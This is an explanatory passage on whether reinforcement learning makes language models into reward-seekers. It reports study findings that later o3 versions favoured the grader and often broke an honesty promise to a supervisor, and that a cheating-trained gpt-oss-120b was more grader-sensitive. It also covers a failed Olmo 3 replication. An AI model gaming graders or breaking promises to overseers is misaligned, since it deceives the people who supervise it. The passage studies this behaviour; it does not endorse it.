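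Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If a developer spreads a million episodes evenly over ten environments, a skill that works in only one of them gets 100,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 1,000. A habit that is useful in every environment gets a million in both cases. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to take over follows roughly a power law in how common reward-seeking is at the start. Each tenfold drop in that starting frequency multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

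Training on more environments favours reward-seeking over serving the user only where graders make mistakes that a model can predict, but a larger set of environments probably includes more of these mistakes.

The most direct evidence about a large run comes from Højmark and colleagues, who found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. The results changed comparatively little during training when the invented documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the later versions hadn't simply become more suggestible.

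In another test, the model promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it in 87% of cases after reading documents stating that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. When the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completing tasks, it did so in 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the first case, so only the documents about a grader that rewarded honesty had much effect.

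Training that rewards cheating makes a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour more. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. These beliefs shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader works in many environments. They also doubt that a wider range of training tasks would remove reward-seeking.

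In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3 but did not find the same effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It differs from o3 in size, training tasks and amount of reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

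The o3 study also doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it compares early and late stages of one run. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of the same model for the same length of time on different numbers of environments, then measure how strongly each copy's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.
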